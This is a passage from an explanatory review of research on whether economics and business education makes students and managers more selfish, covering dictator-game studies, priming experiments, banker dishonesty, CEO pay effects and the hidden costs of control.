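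The table shows how much less of the available money, in percentage points, business students left for the other person than first-term social work students did. The figures are adjusted for age and sex.

| Decision | First-term business students | Final-term business students |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 11 | 18 |
| Dictator game with taking | 3 | 10 |
| Sharing €5 received from another player | 3 | 15 |
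| Sharing €8 | 10 | 17 |
| Sharing €10 | 5 | 10 |
| Sharing €12 | 9 | 11 |

On average the gap was about 7 points in the first term and nearly 14 in the final term. Final-term social work students gave about as much as first-term ones. Petersen and colleagues concluded that selection and teaching contributed roughly equally to the business students' selfishness. The difference between first-term and final-term business students was largest when the first player had kept €10 of the €15, which Petersen and colleagues took as a sign that business training makes students more willing to follow a selfish example.

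After the experiment, the researchers asked final-term students to explain their decisions in small groups. Business students mentioned fairness less often than social work students, and their own interests more often. One said, "If you have the money, you don't really have any incentive to share." But no first-term students took part, so the discussions cannot show whether the business students had learned to reason like this during their degree.

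The main weakness is that the first-term and final-term students were different people. Generous business students may have dropped out or changed subject, or the final-term group may have been less generous from the start. Petersen and colleagues thought this unlikely because the two groups of business students gave similar answers to questionnaires about broad values, such as equality and concern for others. But the questionnaires missed a doubling of the gap in what students gave, so they might also have missed a loss of generous students.

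The experiment also took place in 2010, and business courses may have changed since then. Its estimates are less certain than they look, because each group had only about 50 students and Petersen and colleagues based their margins of error on a small number of recruitment sites, which tends to understate uncertainty. They found that final-term business students varied more than the other groups, which suggests that some changed a good deal and others hardly at all. Studies that report only averages could miss such an effect.

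### Selection against teaching

In Berlin, choices differed between the start and end of the degree but broad values did not, which is almost the reverse of Sundemo and Löfgren's result. Together, the two results don't support a general claim that business education changes what students value but not what they do. The studies' designs better explain the mixed findings. Researchers in Zurich, Washington and Amherst who tracked how the same students used real money found no clear effect of teaching on those who chose economics. Chen and colleagues, who compared similar applicants, found no clear effect either. The evidence that teaching changes students who chose economics or business comes from questionnaires or from comparisons of different people.

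This pattern suggests that a degree has, on average, at most a modest effect on how generous these students are. Selection seems a more reliable cause of their selfishness, though its effect is not very large either. In Zurich it was about 5 percentage points at the first decision, so most new economics and business students still gave. The best evidence of a change in behaviour comes from students at one university who took some economics as part of another degree, and it covers two political causes.

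Some of what researchers call selection may also come from earlier influences, such as economics lessons at school or the wider spread of the theory's ideas that Ghoshal described. Before-and-after studies measure only what a particular course adds to these influences.

### Learning from classmates

A degree also changes whom a student spends time with. Racko, Strauss and Burchell, in *Economics Education and Value Change*, followed 197 economics students in Latvia from the start of their first year to the end of their second. Eighty-five attended the Stockholm School of Economics in Riga, where they took few classes outside their subject and met few students from other departments. The other 112 attended two universities that combined economics with subjects such as philosophy and history.

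The students rated how important various values were as guiding principles in their lives. In both groups, power (status and control over others) and pleasure became more important, while independent thought and action became less important. The importance of power rose more at the Stockholm School. Racko and colleagues also asked how many of the students' close friends were on their programme, how often they went to parties with classmates and how many hours they studied together. At the Stockholm School, students who spent more time with their classmates changed more in the direction the researchers expected. The evidence for this was strongest for independence and weakest for power, where the difference between the schools fell just short of statistical significance.

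Racko and colleagues thought that students at the more isolated school rarely met anyone who challenged the values of economics, and so came to believe that everyone shared them. This resembles Miller's account of the norm of self-interest. But the researchers did not measure what students said to one another or what students thought their classmates believed. The schools also differed in other ways, including the language of instruction.

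Racko and colleagues also had no comparison group outside economics, so the general changes in values may have had little to do with the subject. Most of the students were about 19 when they started, an age when parties and status might become more important to anyone. The study did not examine whether the students cared less about other people, and someone can value pleasure more without becoming more selfish.

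Classmates make it harder to separate the effects of selection and teaching. A conditional cooperator who spent a few months among economics students who made low offers, like Gerlach's, might learn to expect less and so offer less herself. A difference-in-differences study would correctly show that her degree had changed her behaviour, but the change could have come from being around the less generous people who had chosen the same course, rather than from the textbook.

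## What does a brief exposure to the self-interest model do?

Experiments that randomly assign people to short lessons avoid both self-selection and the influence of classmates. They suggest that a few minutes of learning about the self-interest model can make people behave much more selfishly immediately afterwards. It is harder to tell whether the lesson changed what people wanted or only what behaviour they thought was appropriate in that situation.

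### Three lessons on the same games

Ifcher and Zarghamee ran the most informative of these experiments. Their students played the four games, read one of three short lessons on a screen, and then played the games again with new partners.

The self-interest lesson was headed "How to play games such as those you just played". It explained that economists assume all individuals are self-interested and try to maximise their payments, and applied this to the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. Students read, for instance, that a responder does best to accept any offer. The descriptive lesson had the same heading but reported how people actually play, including in an experiment at the University of British Columbia where proposers offered about 45 per cent of their money. The control lesson explained how economists design games but did not suggest how to play them.

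| Average before → after | Self-interest lesson | Descriptive lesson | Control lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer | $8.76 → $4.70 | $8.09 → $7.83 | $8.37 → $7.76 |
| Lowest ultimatum offer accepted | $4.37 → $2.65 | $4.03 → $4.30 | $4.69 → $4.01 |
| Dictator gift | $4.89 → $3.10 | $5.36 → $5.61 | $5.07 → $4.72 |
| Public goods contribution | $6.99 → $5.99 | $6.99 → $7.39 | $6.83 → $6.45 |
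| Defected in the prisoner's dilemma | 59% → 82% | 57% → 73% | 63% → 74% |

Students who read the self-interest lesson cut their offers in the ultimatum game by 46 per cent and their gifts in the dictator game by 36 per cent, while the control group cut each by 7 per cent. Students who read the lesson also became more willing to accept low ultimatum offers. Their defection rate in the prisoner's dilemma rose by 23 percentage points, compared with 11 in the control group. This 12-point difference was only marginally significant, although the result became clearer when Ifcher and Zarghamee excluded students who had misunderstood the game. They found no reliable effect in the public goods game.

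The descriptive lesson changed very little, so thinking about game theory for a few minutes is not enough to make students selfish. Ifcher and Zarghamee were not surprised, since the lesson described students much like their own. Still, the result suggests that a lecturer can teach the same games using evidence of how people play them without reducing students' generosity, at least in the short run.

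The self-interest lesson did not increase proposers' earnings. In the second round, their partners rejected 34 per cent of their offers, compared with 15 per cent in the control group. Proposers who had read the lesson would have earned $9.46 on average from that round, compared with $9.73 in the control group. Their partners' earnings averaged $3.64, half the $7.27 in the control group. Many of these partners had read one of the other lessons and still turned down offers they thought too low. The self-interest lesson had made proposers behave more like *homo economicus* and offer less, but its account of responders was wrong.

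### Why the dictator game matters

A low ultimatum offer is weak evidence of selfishness here, because the student may have wrongly concluded that responders would accept almost anything. She may also have copied the answer from the lesson, which had just worked through that game. The same goes for the prisoner's dilemma.

Neither explanation fits the dictator game, which involves no strategy and was not mentioned in the lesson. Yet gifts fell by about $1.43 more than in the control group. Ifcher and Zarghamee concluded that the assumption of self-interest is enough to change behaviour, even if students' beliefs about others stay the same.

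This is a problem for the view that economics teaching works only by making conditional cooperators more pessimistic, since pessimism alone gives nobody a reason to cut a dictator gift. But beliefs about others could still matter indirectly, through the norm of self-interest. Someone who has just read that economists treat everybody as selfish may suppose that most people in her position keep the money, and so feel less ashamed of keeping it herself.

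The public goods result is puzzling because students who cared less about others, or expected less from them, should have contributed less. Ifcher and Zarghamee suggest that students may not have seen how to apply a lesson about two-player games to a group of four, or that the experiment was too small. Their estimate is compatible with no effect or with an extra fall of about $1.75 from a starting level of $7.

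### Were the students just being obedient?

Participants in experiments often try to do what they think the researcher wants, which economists call a demand effect. The self-interest lesson encouraged this because its heading introduced it as an explanation of how to play, its text described how individuals "should" make decisions, and students played the same games immediately afterward. A student who wanted to please the researcher would have played as the lesson recommended.

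Ifcher and Zarghamee tried to limit the problem by presenting the lessons on individual screens and minimizing contact with the experimenters. Using real money usually discourages people from pleasing the experimenter because doing so costs them some of it, but it doesn't help much here because students who followed the lesson in the dictator game kept more money. Some students may have wanted to keep more all along and taken the lesson as permission.

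However, students who had seemed more generous changed more. Before the games, everyone could give part of a $5 payment to a university fund. Among those who then read the self-interest lesson, students who had given at least $2 cut their dictator gifts by $2.94, compared with 71 cents for students who had given nothing. The more generous students may simply have had more to cut, but the difference shows that the average effect did not come mainly from people who were already reluctant to give.

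Ifcher and Zarghamee also point out that lecturers have authority over students, so classrooms have demand effects too. That is a fair reply to worries about how students answer in class, but Ghoshal was worried about what they do years later, when they no longer have a lecturer to please. A lesson of the same length in favour of generosity would be a useful comparison. If it raised gifts by as much as the self-interest lesson lowered them, the students were probably following whatever advice they had read last.

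The lesson presented self-interest as an assumption, but under a heading worded as advice. A lecturer who introduced it as a simplification and gave examples of people who don't fit it might have much less effect. Ifcher and Zarghamee recommend roughly this, and think that introductory courses often leave such qualifications to the "fine print".

Nobody seems to have directly replicated their experiment, but support for its result comes from experiments that used different texts and measured different outcomes.

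### What people think of greed and of one another

A short text can also affect what people find acceptable, though the evidence for this is thin. In *Economics Education and Greed*, Wang, Malhotra and Murnighan (2012) recruited 92 students who had never taken an economics course. Each read a famous economist's comments on the benefits of self-interest, on its harms, or on the economy of Malaysia, then rated the morality of greed on a ten-point scale. The average rating was 4.48 among those who read about the benefits, 3.35 among those who read about the harms, and 3.76 among those who read about Malaysia.

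Wang and colleagues found a significant difference between the texts for and against self-interest, but this may have been because criticising self-interest made greed seem less acceptable, rather than because praising it made greed seem more so. Testing the effect of praise requires comparing the text for self-interest with the Malaysian text. They report no such test, and judging by their averages and group sizes, the difference would not have been significant. The texts also had no discernible effect on how useful students thought greed was for profits or innovation. This counts slightly against a demand effect, since students who wanted to please the researchers could have praised greed on every question.

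In another of their studies, students played a dictator game immediately after a class, choosing whether to keep $5 or $9.25 of $10. Among students from other majors, 8 of 13 leaving an economics class kept $9.25, compared with 1 of 13 leaving an education class. The groups were very small and the students had chosen their classes, but the timing raises the possibility that the lecture they had just heard mattered as well as the whole course.

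Xin and Liu (2013), in *Homo Economicus Belief Inhibits Trust*, tested expectations more directly. In their first experiment, 62 students at a Chinese university copied out a 187-character passage, supposedly for a handwriting study. Half copied an introduction to *homo economicus* and half a passage about methods in psychology. They then answered three questions about trust and said how much of 10 yuan they would send to a partner in a trust game. Those who had copied the economics passage said they would send 5.02 yuan on average, compared with 6.84 yuan for the others.

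One of the three trust questions was whether people are mostly helpful or mostly self-interested. A student who has just copied out a passage saying that people are self-interested may repeat it without having changed her mind. The trust game is better evidence, but Xin and Liu ran it as a survey and gave everyone a pen, so students gave up no real money by sending it. In two further experiments, they replaced the passage with profit calculations in one and the role of a company manager in the other, and measured trust only with the three questions. The manager experiment was the largest, with 114 students, and its result was only marginally significant.

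At most, Xin and Liu's results suggest that the theory of *homo economicus* can lower expectations of other people for a short time. A few minutes of copying cannot support their broader suggestion that belief in the theory may help to explain why trust has declined in China over recent decades.

### Economic words without economic theory

Some researchers exposed people to words associated with business, a technique called priming, instead of teaching them the self-interest model. Molinsky, Grant and Margolis (2012), in *The bedside manner of homo economicus*, asked 50 managers to unscramble 30 sentences. For about half of the managers, 15 of the sentences concerned economics, such as "they earn high profits". The managers then wrote what they would say to two employees: a colleague without a car who kept missing early meetings, and a man who had hoped to move to Los Angeles near his family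 but was being sent to Atlanta. Two raters scored the replies for compassion from 1 to 7. Managers who had seen the economic words scored about 2.8 in both cases, while the others scored 3.5 and 3.8.

In a second experiment, 80 students wrote to other students who were supposedly losing $3,000 scholarships, and again economic words made the letters less compassionate. In a third, with 137 economics students, those who had seen economic words would have given a student losing a scholarship 24.5 minutes of their time, compared with 30 minutes for the rest. When the bad news was about losing a place on a football team, the words made no significant difference. Molinsky and colleagues had predicted this, on the theory that economic words affect people only when the situation seems economic.

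They proposed that the words made people feel less empathy and made emotion seem unprofessional. The evidence for each explanation varied between experiments. In the scholarship letter experiment, the economic word list itself included "professional" and "businesslike", so it is unsurprising that students then worried more about looking unprofessional.

A bigger concern is that the main results were all close to the threshold for statistical significance. The test statistics imply that if the words had no effect, differences as large as those in compassion would still arise by chance about 3 to 5 per cent of the time. If all four effects were real, at least one result would usually be much clearer. Priming research in general also has a poor replication record. Molinsky and colleagues took their word task from a tradition whose best-known finding was that people walk more slowly after reading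 words associated with old age. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues timed walkers automatically and could not reproduce this finding, except when the experimenters expected people to slow down. In 2014 a large collaboration called Many Labs tested whether reminding people of money affected their support for the existing social system, and found no effect across 36 samples.

Larger experiments in *Large Effects of Small Cues* (Snir, Levy and colleagues, 2024) give the idea somewhat better support. Students in Israel and the United States imagined being vice president of a pest control company whose profits had fallen. Keeping all 196 exterminators would leave a small profit, while keeping 100 would bring the largest profit. Before deciding, 643 students solved a word puzzle that contained either neutral words such as "umbrella" or economic ones such as "inflation" and "monopoly". In both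 countries, the economic words led students to keep about 10 fewer workers. In a later experiment with 595 students, words such as "charity" and "equality" led students to keep about 12 more workers in Israel and 8 more in the United States.

The words affected economics students and others to a similar extent. In the first Israeli sample, economics students kept about 13 fewer workers than other students, a difference slightly larger than the effect of the five-minute puzzle. Snir and colleagues argue that economics students may want much the same things as other students but are quicker to see a problem as a business problem because of their training. The training explanation fits poorly with their own data, since economics students in their first week laid off as many workers as more experienced ones. Either the new students already had this habit when they arrived, or they differed from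 other students in some other way.

In this exercise, the profits from laying off workers go to the three families who own the company. The imaginary vice president gains nothing, so the layoffs are not selfish in the usual sense. In agency theory, a student who maximises profits is a loyal agent, and one who keeps every worker is spending the owners' money on people she feels sorry for. The result shows that economic words can make people less concerned about employees, but it is not evidence that those words make people cheat their employers.

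### The Wall Street Game

The name of a game can have the same effect as a word puzzle. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had 48 men at Stanford University play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Some heard it called the Wall Street Game and others the Community Game, although the payoffs were identical. Players of the Community Game cooperated far more. People who knew the players had predicted who would cooperate, but the players' reputations did not predict their choices. The name also had a much larger effect than the predictors expected. A second experiment with Israeli pilots and their instructors gave similar results.

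The name probably changed what these players thought the game was about and what they expected from their partners, who had heard it too. That is enough to change a conditional cooperator's choice. No one had taught the players anything about human nature, and they had no reason to change their values between hearing the name and making their first choice. A teaching note from the law school Mitchell Hamline (2024) describes a version in which players can make agreements, and reports that those playing the Community Game were less likely to break them. If that result holds up, names may affect opportunism as well as simple self-interest.

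If Hellmich's account is right, an economics course could work similarly, by teaching students to see more situations as Wall Street Games.

### Bankers and coin tosses

The best-known test of whether a professional setting makes people dishonest is *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014). It asked about 200 bank employees to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. The employees knew which results would earn them money. The researchers could not tell whether any individual had lied, since someone who reports eight winning tosses may have been lucky. But if a hundred people report 580 winning tosses out of 1,000, some of them almost certainly lied.

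Cohn and colleagues found that bankers were honest on average unless they were reminded of their profession. They estimated that about 26 per cent of the bankers who received the reminder cheated. Similar reminders had no such effect on students or on employees in other industries, including manufacturing and pharmaceuticals. The researchers concluded that the culture of banking weakens the norm of honesty.

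Unlike the four games, this experiment measured opportunism, but the explanation for its result is open to question. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior*, argued that the bankers may have been acting as their profession requires, and that the experiment could not distinguish this from a bad business culture. The bankers had also spent years in their industry, so a reminder of it could have brought back anything they had learned there, whether or not it came from economic theory.

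Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, ran the experiment at other banks. They tested 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East and 620 of a bank in Asia, according to the news site Inverse. Some people cheated after being reminded of banking, but neither group showed significant dishonesty. Rahwan and colleagues advised caution in applying the 2014 finding to other populations.

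Their result does not refute the original, because the banks were different and had chosen to take part. The researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. Alain Cohn and his co-authors replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to let researchers in. That may be true, but the original finding also came mainly from one large bank. Reminding bankers of their work evidently does not make them dishonest everywhere, and critics of business schools should not cite the 2014 result as evidence that it does.

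### How long does the effect last?

In all these experiments, the researchers measured the effect within minutes of the text, puzzle or reminder. Ifcher and Zarghamee list how long it lasts among the main questions they left open. In their study, students who had already taken an economics course at Santa Clara offered $8.37 in the first ultimatum game, almost the same as the others' $8.42. After a short lesson, offers fell by over $3 more than in the control group. If the courses had contained a similar lesson and its effect had lasted, the students who had taken them should have started with much lower offers than the others.

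In the dictator game, there is less reason to think that the effect fades. Students who had taken an economics course initially gave $1.40 less than the others, a gap about as large as the lesson's effect. This gap could be a lasting result of the course, or less generous students may have chosen economics in the first place.

Earlier teaching did not make students less responsive to the self-interest lesson either. Those who had studied economics or game theory reduced their offers and gifts by about as much as those who had studied neither. As responders, the first group lowered the smallest offer they would accept by $2.76, compared with 97 cents for the others, and their defection rate ended at 93 per cent, against 70 per cent. If earlier teaching had permanently changed these students, the new lesson should have had less effect on them. It seems more likely that they already knew the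 model and started to use it when they had reason to think it was relevant.

Molinsky and colleagues argue that even a short-lived effect could matter to people whose work constantly reminds them of the model, because offices contain stronger economic cues than a page of jumbled sentences. But they admit that their experiments excluded most other influences. A manager who has to dismiss someone sees the person's face as well as the budget, and both could affect how she acts.

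Longer exposure is difficult to assign at random, but Yale Law School assigns first-term students to instructors by chance, and Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2009) used this to compare them. In dictator games that varied the cost of giving, students whose instructors stressed economic ideas were more selfish and cared more about increasing the total amount of money, while students of instructors from the humanities cared more about dividing it equally. A semester of microeconomics in Amherst, by contrast, had no discernible effect. One possible reason is that the law students had not chosen economics as their main subject, like the students in Washington who gave less after taking it alongside another subject. The instructors may also have differed in more than their economics, and a respected teacher can influence students in ways that a textbook model cannot.

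## Does the assumption change how firms are run and how employees respond?

Ghoshal was more concerned with how students later run companies than with how they divide $10. Researchers can use company records to compare firms run by business graduates with other firms, but they can seldom tell from the records why a manager did something. The evidence on employees comes mainly from laboratory games, where researchers can see exactly how people react to control but the stakes are small.

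### Pay under managers with business degrees

*Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025) examines 1,300 listed companies in the United States and 2,366 Danish firms of many sizes that appointed a chief executive with a business degree for the first time. It compares the changes at these firms with those at firms that never had such a manager during the period, allowing for industry, region and size. This is the difference-in-differences method again, applied to firms instead of students.

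| Change after about five years, relative to other firms | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay | −6% | −3% |
| Labour share | −5 points | −3 points |
| Return on assets | +1.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Output, employment and investment | No clear change | No clear change |

The labour share is the part of the value a firm adds that goes to its employees. Most firms raised pay more slowly than elsewhere, rather than cutting it in cash terms, and the money saved went to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. Output did not grow faster, so the higher profits seem to have come mainly from lower labour costs.

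The evidence on pay is stronger than the evidence on the labour share. American records contain sales but not value added, so Acemoglu and colleagues converted a 1.7-point fall in wages as a share of sales into the 5-point fall in the labour share. The labour share at these American firms also seems to have been falling already, and once they allowed for that trend, they could not rule out that the new managers had no effect on it.

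The researchers traced the slower pay growth to what firms did when foreign demand raised their profits. A Danish firm that sells pumps to Germany, for example, earns more when German demand for pumps rises, whoever runs it. When foreign demand raised profit per worker by 10 per cent, wages rose by about 1.1 per cent at firms run by managers without business degrees but did not rise at firms run by business graduates. For someone earning $50,000, a 1.1 per cent rise is $550 a year. When foreign demand fell, neither kind of manager cut wages.

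A manager who keeps a windfall for the shareholders is a loyal agent of the owners, like the students who dismissed exterminators to raise profits. She need not deceive anyone, so this is not opportunism in Williamson's sense. She also does not gain much herself. Chief executives with business degrees earned 2.5 per cent more than comparable chief executives without them in the United States, and 9.7 per cent more in Denmark.

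Some employees might still feel cheated if they had accepted modest pay in lean years on the understanding that the firm would share its profits in good ones. Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in 1988 that hostile takeovers can enrich shareholders by breaking such unwritten understandings. A new chief executive could do the same, but pay records do not show what her predecessor had led employees to expect.

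### Did business school teach them to do it?

A board that wants to hold down wages might hire a business graduate to do it, and pay would then fall behind because of the board's plans rather than the manager's education. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and colleagues looked separately at firms whose previous manager had retired or, in Denmark, died. The results were similar.

Acemoglu and colleagues also used the make-up of American boards. When a chief executive retires, a board with more outside directors who hold business degrees is more likely to choose a business graduate. Pay at firms with such boards grew at much the same rate as elsewhere before the retirement, but fell behind afterwards. The similar growth beforehand suggests that the directors were not holding pay down themselves. They may still have picked the new manager because they wanted slower wage growth, but the researchers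 answer that even then, business graduates must be better at slowing it.

A difference in how managers with business degrees behave doesn't show that the degree caused it, because people who are reluctant to share profits may be more likely to go to business school. An earlier version of the paper, *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2022), tested for this selection effect in Denmark using the influence of role models on what students choose to study. If a role model leads one of two otherwise similar students to take a business degree, a later difference in how they pay employees probably comes from the degree. The 2022 version concluded that education, not selection, explained the results. The argument fails if role models also shape how students think about wages, which seems quite possible. The 2025 version omits this test and defers the question to a companion paper,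 so the case for a teaching effect is unfinished.

Danish managers who took their business degrees after 1980, when schools had begun to put more emphasis on shareholder value, reduced earnings per worker by 3.6 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for those with older degrees. The change in teaching could explain this difference, but so could a change in who applied.

Managers with economics degrees had no similar effect on pay in Denmark. This weakens the case for blaming the self-interest model, because economics students learn it at least as thoroughly as business students do. A more likely cause is the doctrine that managers should put shareholders before everyone else. After business graduates took over American companies, the companies' annual reports used more words about shareholder value and cost-cutting, while the use of words about employees did not change significantly. Agency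 theory helped to make that doctrine respectable, but one can believe that people are selfish without believing that a company should be run for its shareholders, or vice versa.

The new priorities also outlasted the managers who brought them. When someone without a business degree later took over, annual reports still emphasized shareholder value, and employees' pay did not recover. These firms were often in trouble by then, which makes the comparison less reliable, but the result fits the institutional route that Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton described.

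The economist David Spencer, writing for LSE Business Review, thinks that critics of business schools exaggerate the power of ideas. In his view, owners have always had more power than workers, and this would produce bad management whatever professors taught. The Danish and American results are evidence against part of his objection, because firms in the same industry and region treated employees differently depending on who ran them. But the results don't rule out that owners choose managers whose education suits what the owners already want.

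### Fewer conglomerates

If executives learn from agency theory to serve shareholders, it should also discourage them from serving themselves at shareholders' expense. Diversification, in which a company buys businesses in unrelated industries, is a good test. An investor who wants to own both a steel company and a food company can buy shares in each. She gains little if the steel company pays a premium to take over the food company, but the steel company's chief executive gets a bigger company to run and a safer job. Agency theorists therefore tended to see conglomerates as something managers built for their own benefit.

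Jung and Shin (2019), in *Learning Not to Diversify*, studied 640 American corporations between 1985 and 2015 and argued that changes in MBA teaching contributed to the decline of diversification. Yang (2018), in *How The MBA Changed CEO Decision Making*, reports that chief executives who took the degree before the 1970s were 17 per cent more likely to diversify, those who took it in the 1970s were 24 per cent less likely, and later graduates were 30 per cent less likely.

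The idea that people who dislike conglomerates choose to take MBAs doesn't easily explain this reversal, because the earlier graduates liked conglomerates. The later graduates may have differed from the earlier ones in other ways, but their actions matched what their professors had started to recommend.

So executives who had probably learned agency theory did less of something the theory treats as self-serving. If the theory was right about conglomerates, learning it made these executives better agents and made its picture of managers less accurate. Ghoshal expected that teaching the theory would make managers behave worse and so make its picture of them more accurate. But the same lesson, that the company belongs to its shareholders, would also explain why business graduates did not share windfalls with employees. Whether the lesson improved their conduct depends on whom one thinks they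 should serve.

### Flattering the accounts

Miller and Xu (2017), in *MBA CEOs, Short-Term Management and Performance*, come closer to measuring opportunism by looking for earnings management, in which executives use their discretion over accounting to make profits look higher. For example, a company can raise this year's reported profit by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay. It can also raise profit by cutting research and development, which leaves it with fewer new products later.

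Miller and Xu studied American companies run by 5,004 chief executives between 2003 and 2013, about 37 per cent of whom had MBAs. They measured earnings management as the gap between a company's reported profit and its cash flow, minus the gap expected from its sales and equipment. This unexplained part of profit was higher by 0.8 per cent of the company's assets under executives with MBAs than under those without, and research spending was lower by 1.4 per cent of assets. Both practices were associated with faster growth in the chief executive's pay and a later fall in the company's market valuation.

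An executive who inflates profits to increase her pay is behaving opportunistically, because she misleads investors who rely on the accounts. But accounting always involves judgement, so an unusual figure may be honest. Spending less on research deceives nobody and is sometimes the right decision.

When Miller and Xu matched each company with a similar one in the same industry and year, the gaps in earnings management and research spending also shrank, each to about 0.4 per cent of assets. Matched companies can still differ in ways the records don't show. Acemoglu and colleagues followed the same firms before and after a business graduate took over, and found no change in research spending in either country. They counted all business degrees, not just MBAs, but their finding suggests that some of the gap Miller and Xu found comes from the kind of company that hires executives with MBAs.

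Miller and Xu considered whether the practices came from weak managers trying to look better than they were. They found the practices were more common among graduates of the top 20 MBA programmes, which counts against incompetence as an explanation. But this finding seems to conflict with their main estimates, in which attending a top school is associated with less earnings management and more research.

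Miller and Xu also acknowledge that people who favour short-term practices may choose to take an MBA. *A Fleeting Glory* (2016), their earlier paper on 444 chief executives who had appeared on magazine covers, could not rule out a similar selection effect. It concluded that an MBA "either fosters or is related to" self-serving behaviour, wording that fits either a teaching effect or a selection effect.

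### Judges who took an economics course

American courts provide better evidence that teaching can change professional decisions. The Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran an intensive economics course that almost half of federal judges attended between 1976 and 1999. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) compared each judge's decisions before and after attending, using published appeal court opinions and a million criminal sentences.

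After the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed harsher sentences. In a 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues estimated the increase in sentence length at 20 per cent, or ten months, in the period after a Supreme Court decision gave judges more discretion. According to a 2022 abstract, the judges also became more lenient towards companies in antitrust cases.

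Selection is less of a worry here than with business schools. The course attracted judges of all backgrounds, had more applicants than places and, as Ash and colleagues explain, admitted judges in the order they applied. Each judge is also compared with herself, so lasting differences between judges who attended and those who did not cannot explain the result. A judge might still have applied because she was already becoming interested in economics, in which case her decisions might have changed without the course.

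The judges gained nothing by ruling against a regulator or sending someone to prison for longer, so the course had not made them more selfish or opportunistic. They seem to have changed their minds about what courts should do. An economic view of offenders may be part of the reason they gave longer sentences. Suppose a fraud brings in $10,000 and the police catch one offender in ten. A fine of more than $100,000 will deter someone who weighs only the average gain and loss. A judge who comes to believe that defendants make this calculation has a reason to punish more severely, even if she is as honest as before.

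Similarly, a manager who learns to expect opportunism might tighten her controls while remaining honest herself. The evidence from judges is some of the best that economics teaching can change how people in authority treat others. It does not show that the self-interest assumption caused this change, since the course covered much else, including the costs of regulation.

### When a principal imposes a minimum

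The next step in Ghoshal and Moran's cycle is the employees' reaction, on which the company records provide limited evidence. After a business graduate took over an American company, the share of employees leaving rose by 4.4 percentage points, and well-paid employees were especially likely to go. Productivity did not change significantly. It should have fallen if employees had resented the new manager enough to work much less, although Acemoglu and colleagues think improvements elsewhere may have offset such a loss. But slower pay growth is not the same as distrust, and the records don't show how closely managers watched their staff.

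In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) studied distrust directly with a simple game. An agent starts with 120 points and a principal with none. The agent chooses how many points to give up, and the principal receives twice that number. The points given up stand for an employee's effort, which benefits the employer more than it burdens the employee.

Before the agent chooses, the principal can let her give any amount or require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version. A self-interested agent gives exactly the minimum if there is one and nothing otherwise. A principal who believes agents are self-interested should therefore always impose the minimum, since it costs him nothing.

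When the principal could require at least 10 points, agents gave 23 on average if he set no minimum and 17.5 if he did, so he earned 46 points by trusting the agent and 35 by controlling her. A minimum of 5 reduced the average more, from about 25 points to about 12. A minimum of 20 caused no such loss, because it made agents who would otherwise have given little give a good deal more. About seven in ten principals who could set a minimum of 5 or 10 chose not to, so most of them seem to have expected that control would lower their income.

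An average like this combines people who give more under control with people who give less. Suppose that, of 100 agents, 30 would give nothing if left free to choose and 70 would give 33 points each, for an average of about 23. A required minimum of 10 makes each of the 30 give 10 points more, so the average can fall to 17.5 only if the other 70 cut their contributions to about 21. If they cut them only to 30, the average would rise to 24 and the principal would do better with the minimum. Control can therefore benefit the principal even when most people dislike it, provided they dislike it only mildly or enough people are selfish.

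Most of the agents who reacted badly told Kosfeld and Falk that they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Another version of the game supports this. When the experimenters set the minimum, so that it did not signal the principal's distrust, agents gave more than when the principal had chosen to impose it.

Later experiments found weaker effects. In a study published in 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants. Some agents again gave less under control, but these reductions were usually smaller than the extra amount the minimum forced others to give. In the same year, Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider reported that a minimum often did not reduce effort when the two sides had agreed on it informally. People evidently can resent control, but how many do, and how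 strongly, depends on who they are and how the control is introduced, so a manager cannot simply assume whether supervision will backfire.

Even in the original experiment, the agents were not opportunists. They had promised nothing, and the principal could see exactly what they gave. An agent who cuts her contribution from 33 points to 21 is being less generous, much like a player who gives less in a dictator game. An employee who resents supervision might also start to lie about her hours, but this game gave agents no chance to deceive anyone.

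### Fines at Israeli day-care centres

In a field experiment, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa. When parents were late, a teacher had to stay behind until they came. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late, while the other four introduced no fine.

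After six of the centres introduced the fine, lateness there rose over the next few weeks until it was roughly twice as common as before. It did not rise at the four centres without a fine. If parents cared only about money and convenience, the fine should have made fewer of them late. When the six centres dropped the fine after about three months, parents kept arriving late as often as they had under it.

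*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) suggests two explanations for how parents responded to the fine. The first is that parents who came late had been imposing on a teacher, and probably felt bad about it, but with the fine they were buying extra child care at a low price. The second is that the fine gave parents information. A parent who hadn't known what would happen if she was often late, and had perhaps feared that the centre would expel her child, now learned that it would cost 10 shekels.

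The second explanation requires no change in anyone's values. A self-interested parent would also come late more often once she discovered how small the penalty was. This also explains why the lateness persisted after the fine ended, since she would remember what she had learned. A larger fine might have worked under either explanation.

Late parents were not being opportunistic, because they paid what the centre charged and concealed nothing. The fine did not necessarily signal distrust either. The experiment adds to the laboratory game by showing that a mild penalty can make behaviour worse outside the laboratory. It also shows that removing the penalty may not undo the damage, as in the earlier example of the owner who removed a supervisor.

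### How much of the cycle has anyone observed?

Ghoshal and Moran's cycle is complete only if the employees' reaction leads the manager to tighten her controls. Kosfeld and Falk tested how employees respond to a control. Gneezy and Rustichini tested how parents respond to one, which is comparable if parents count as agents. Neither experiment tracked what the person in charge did next.

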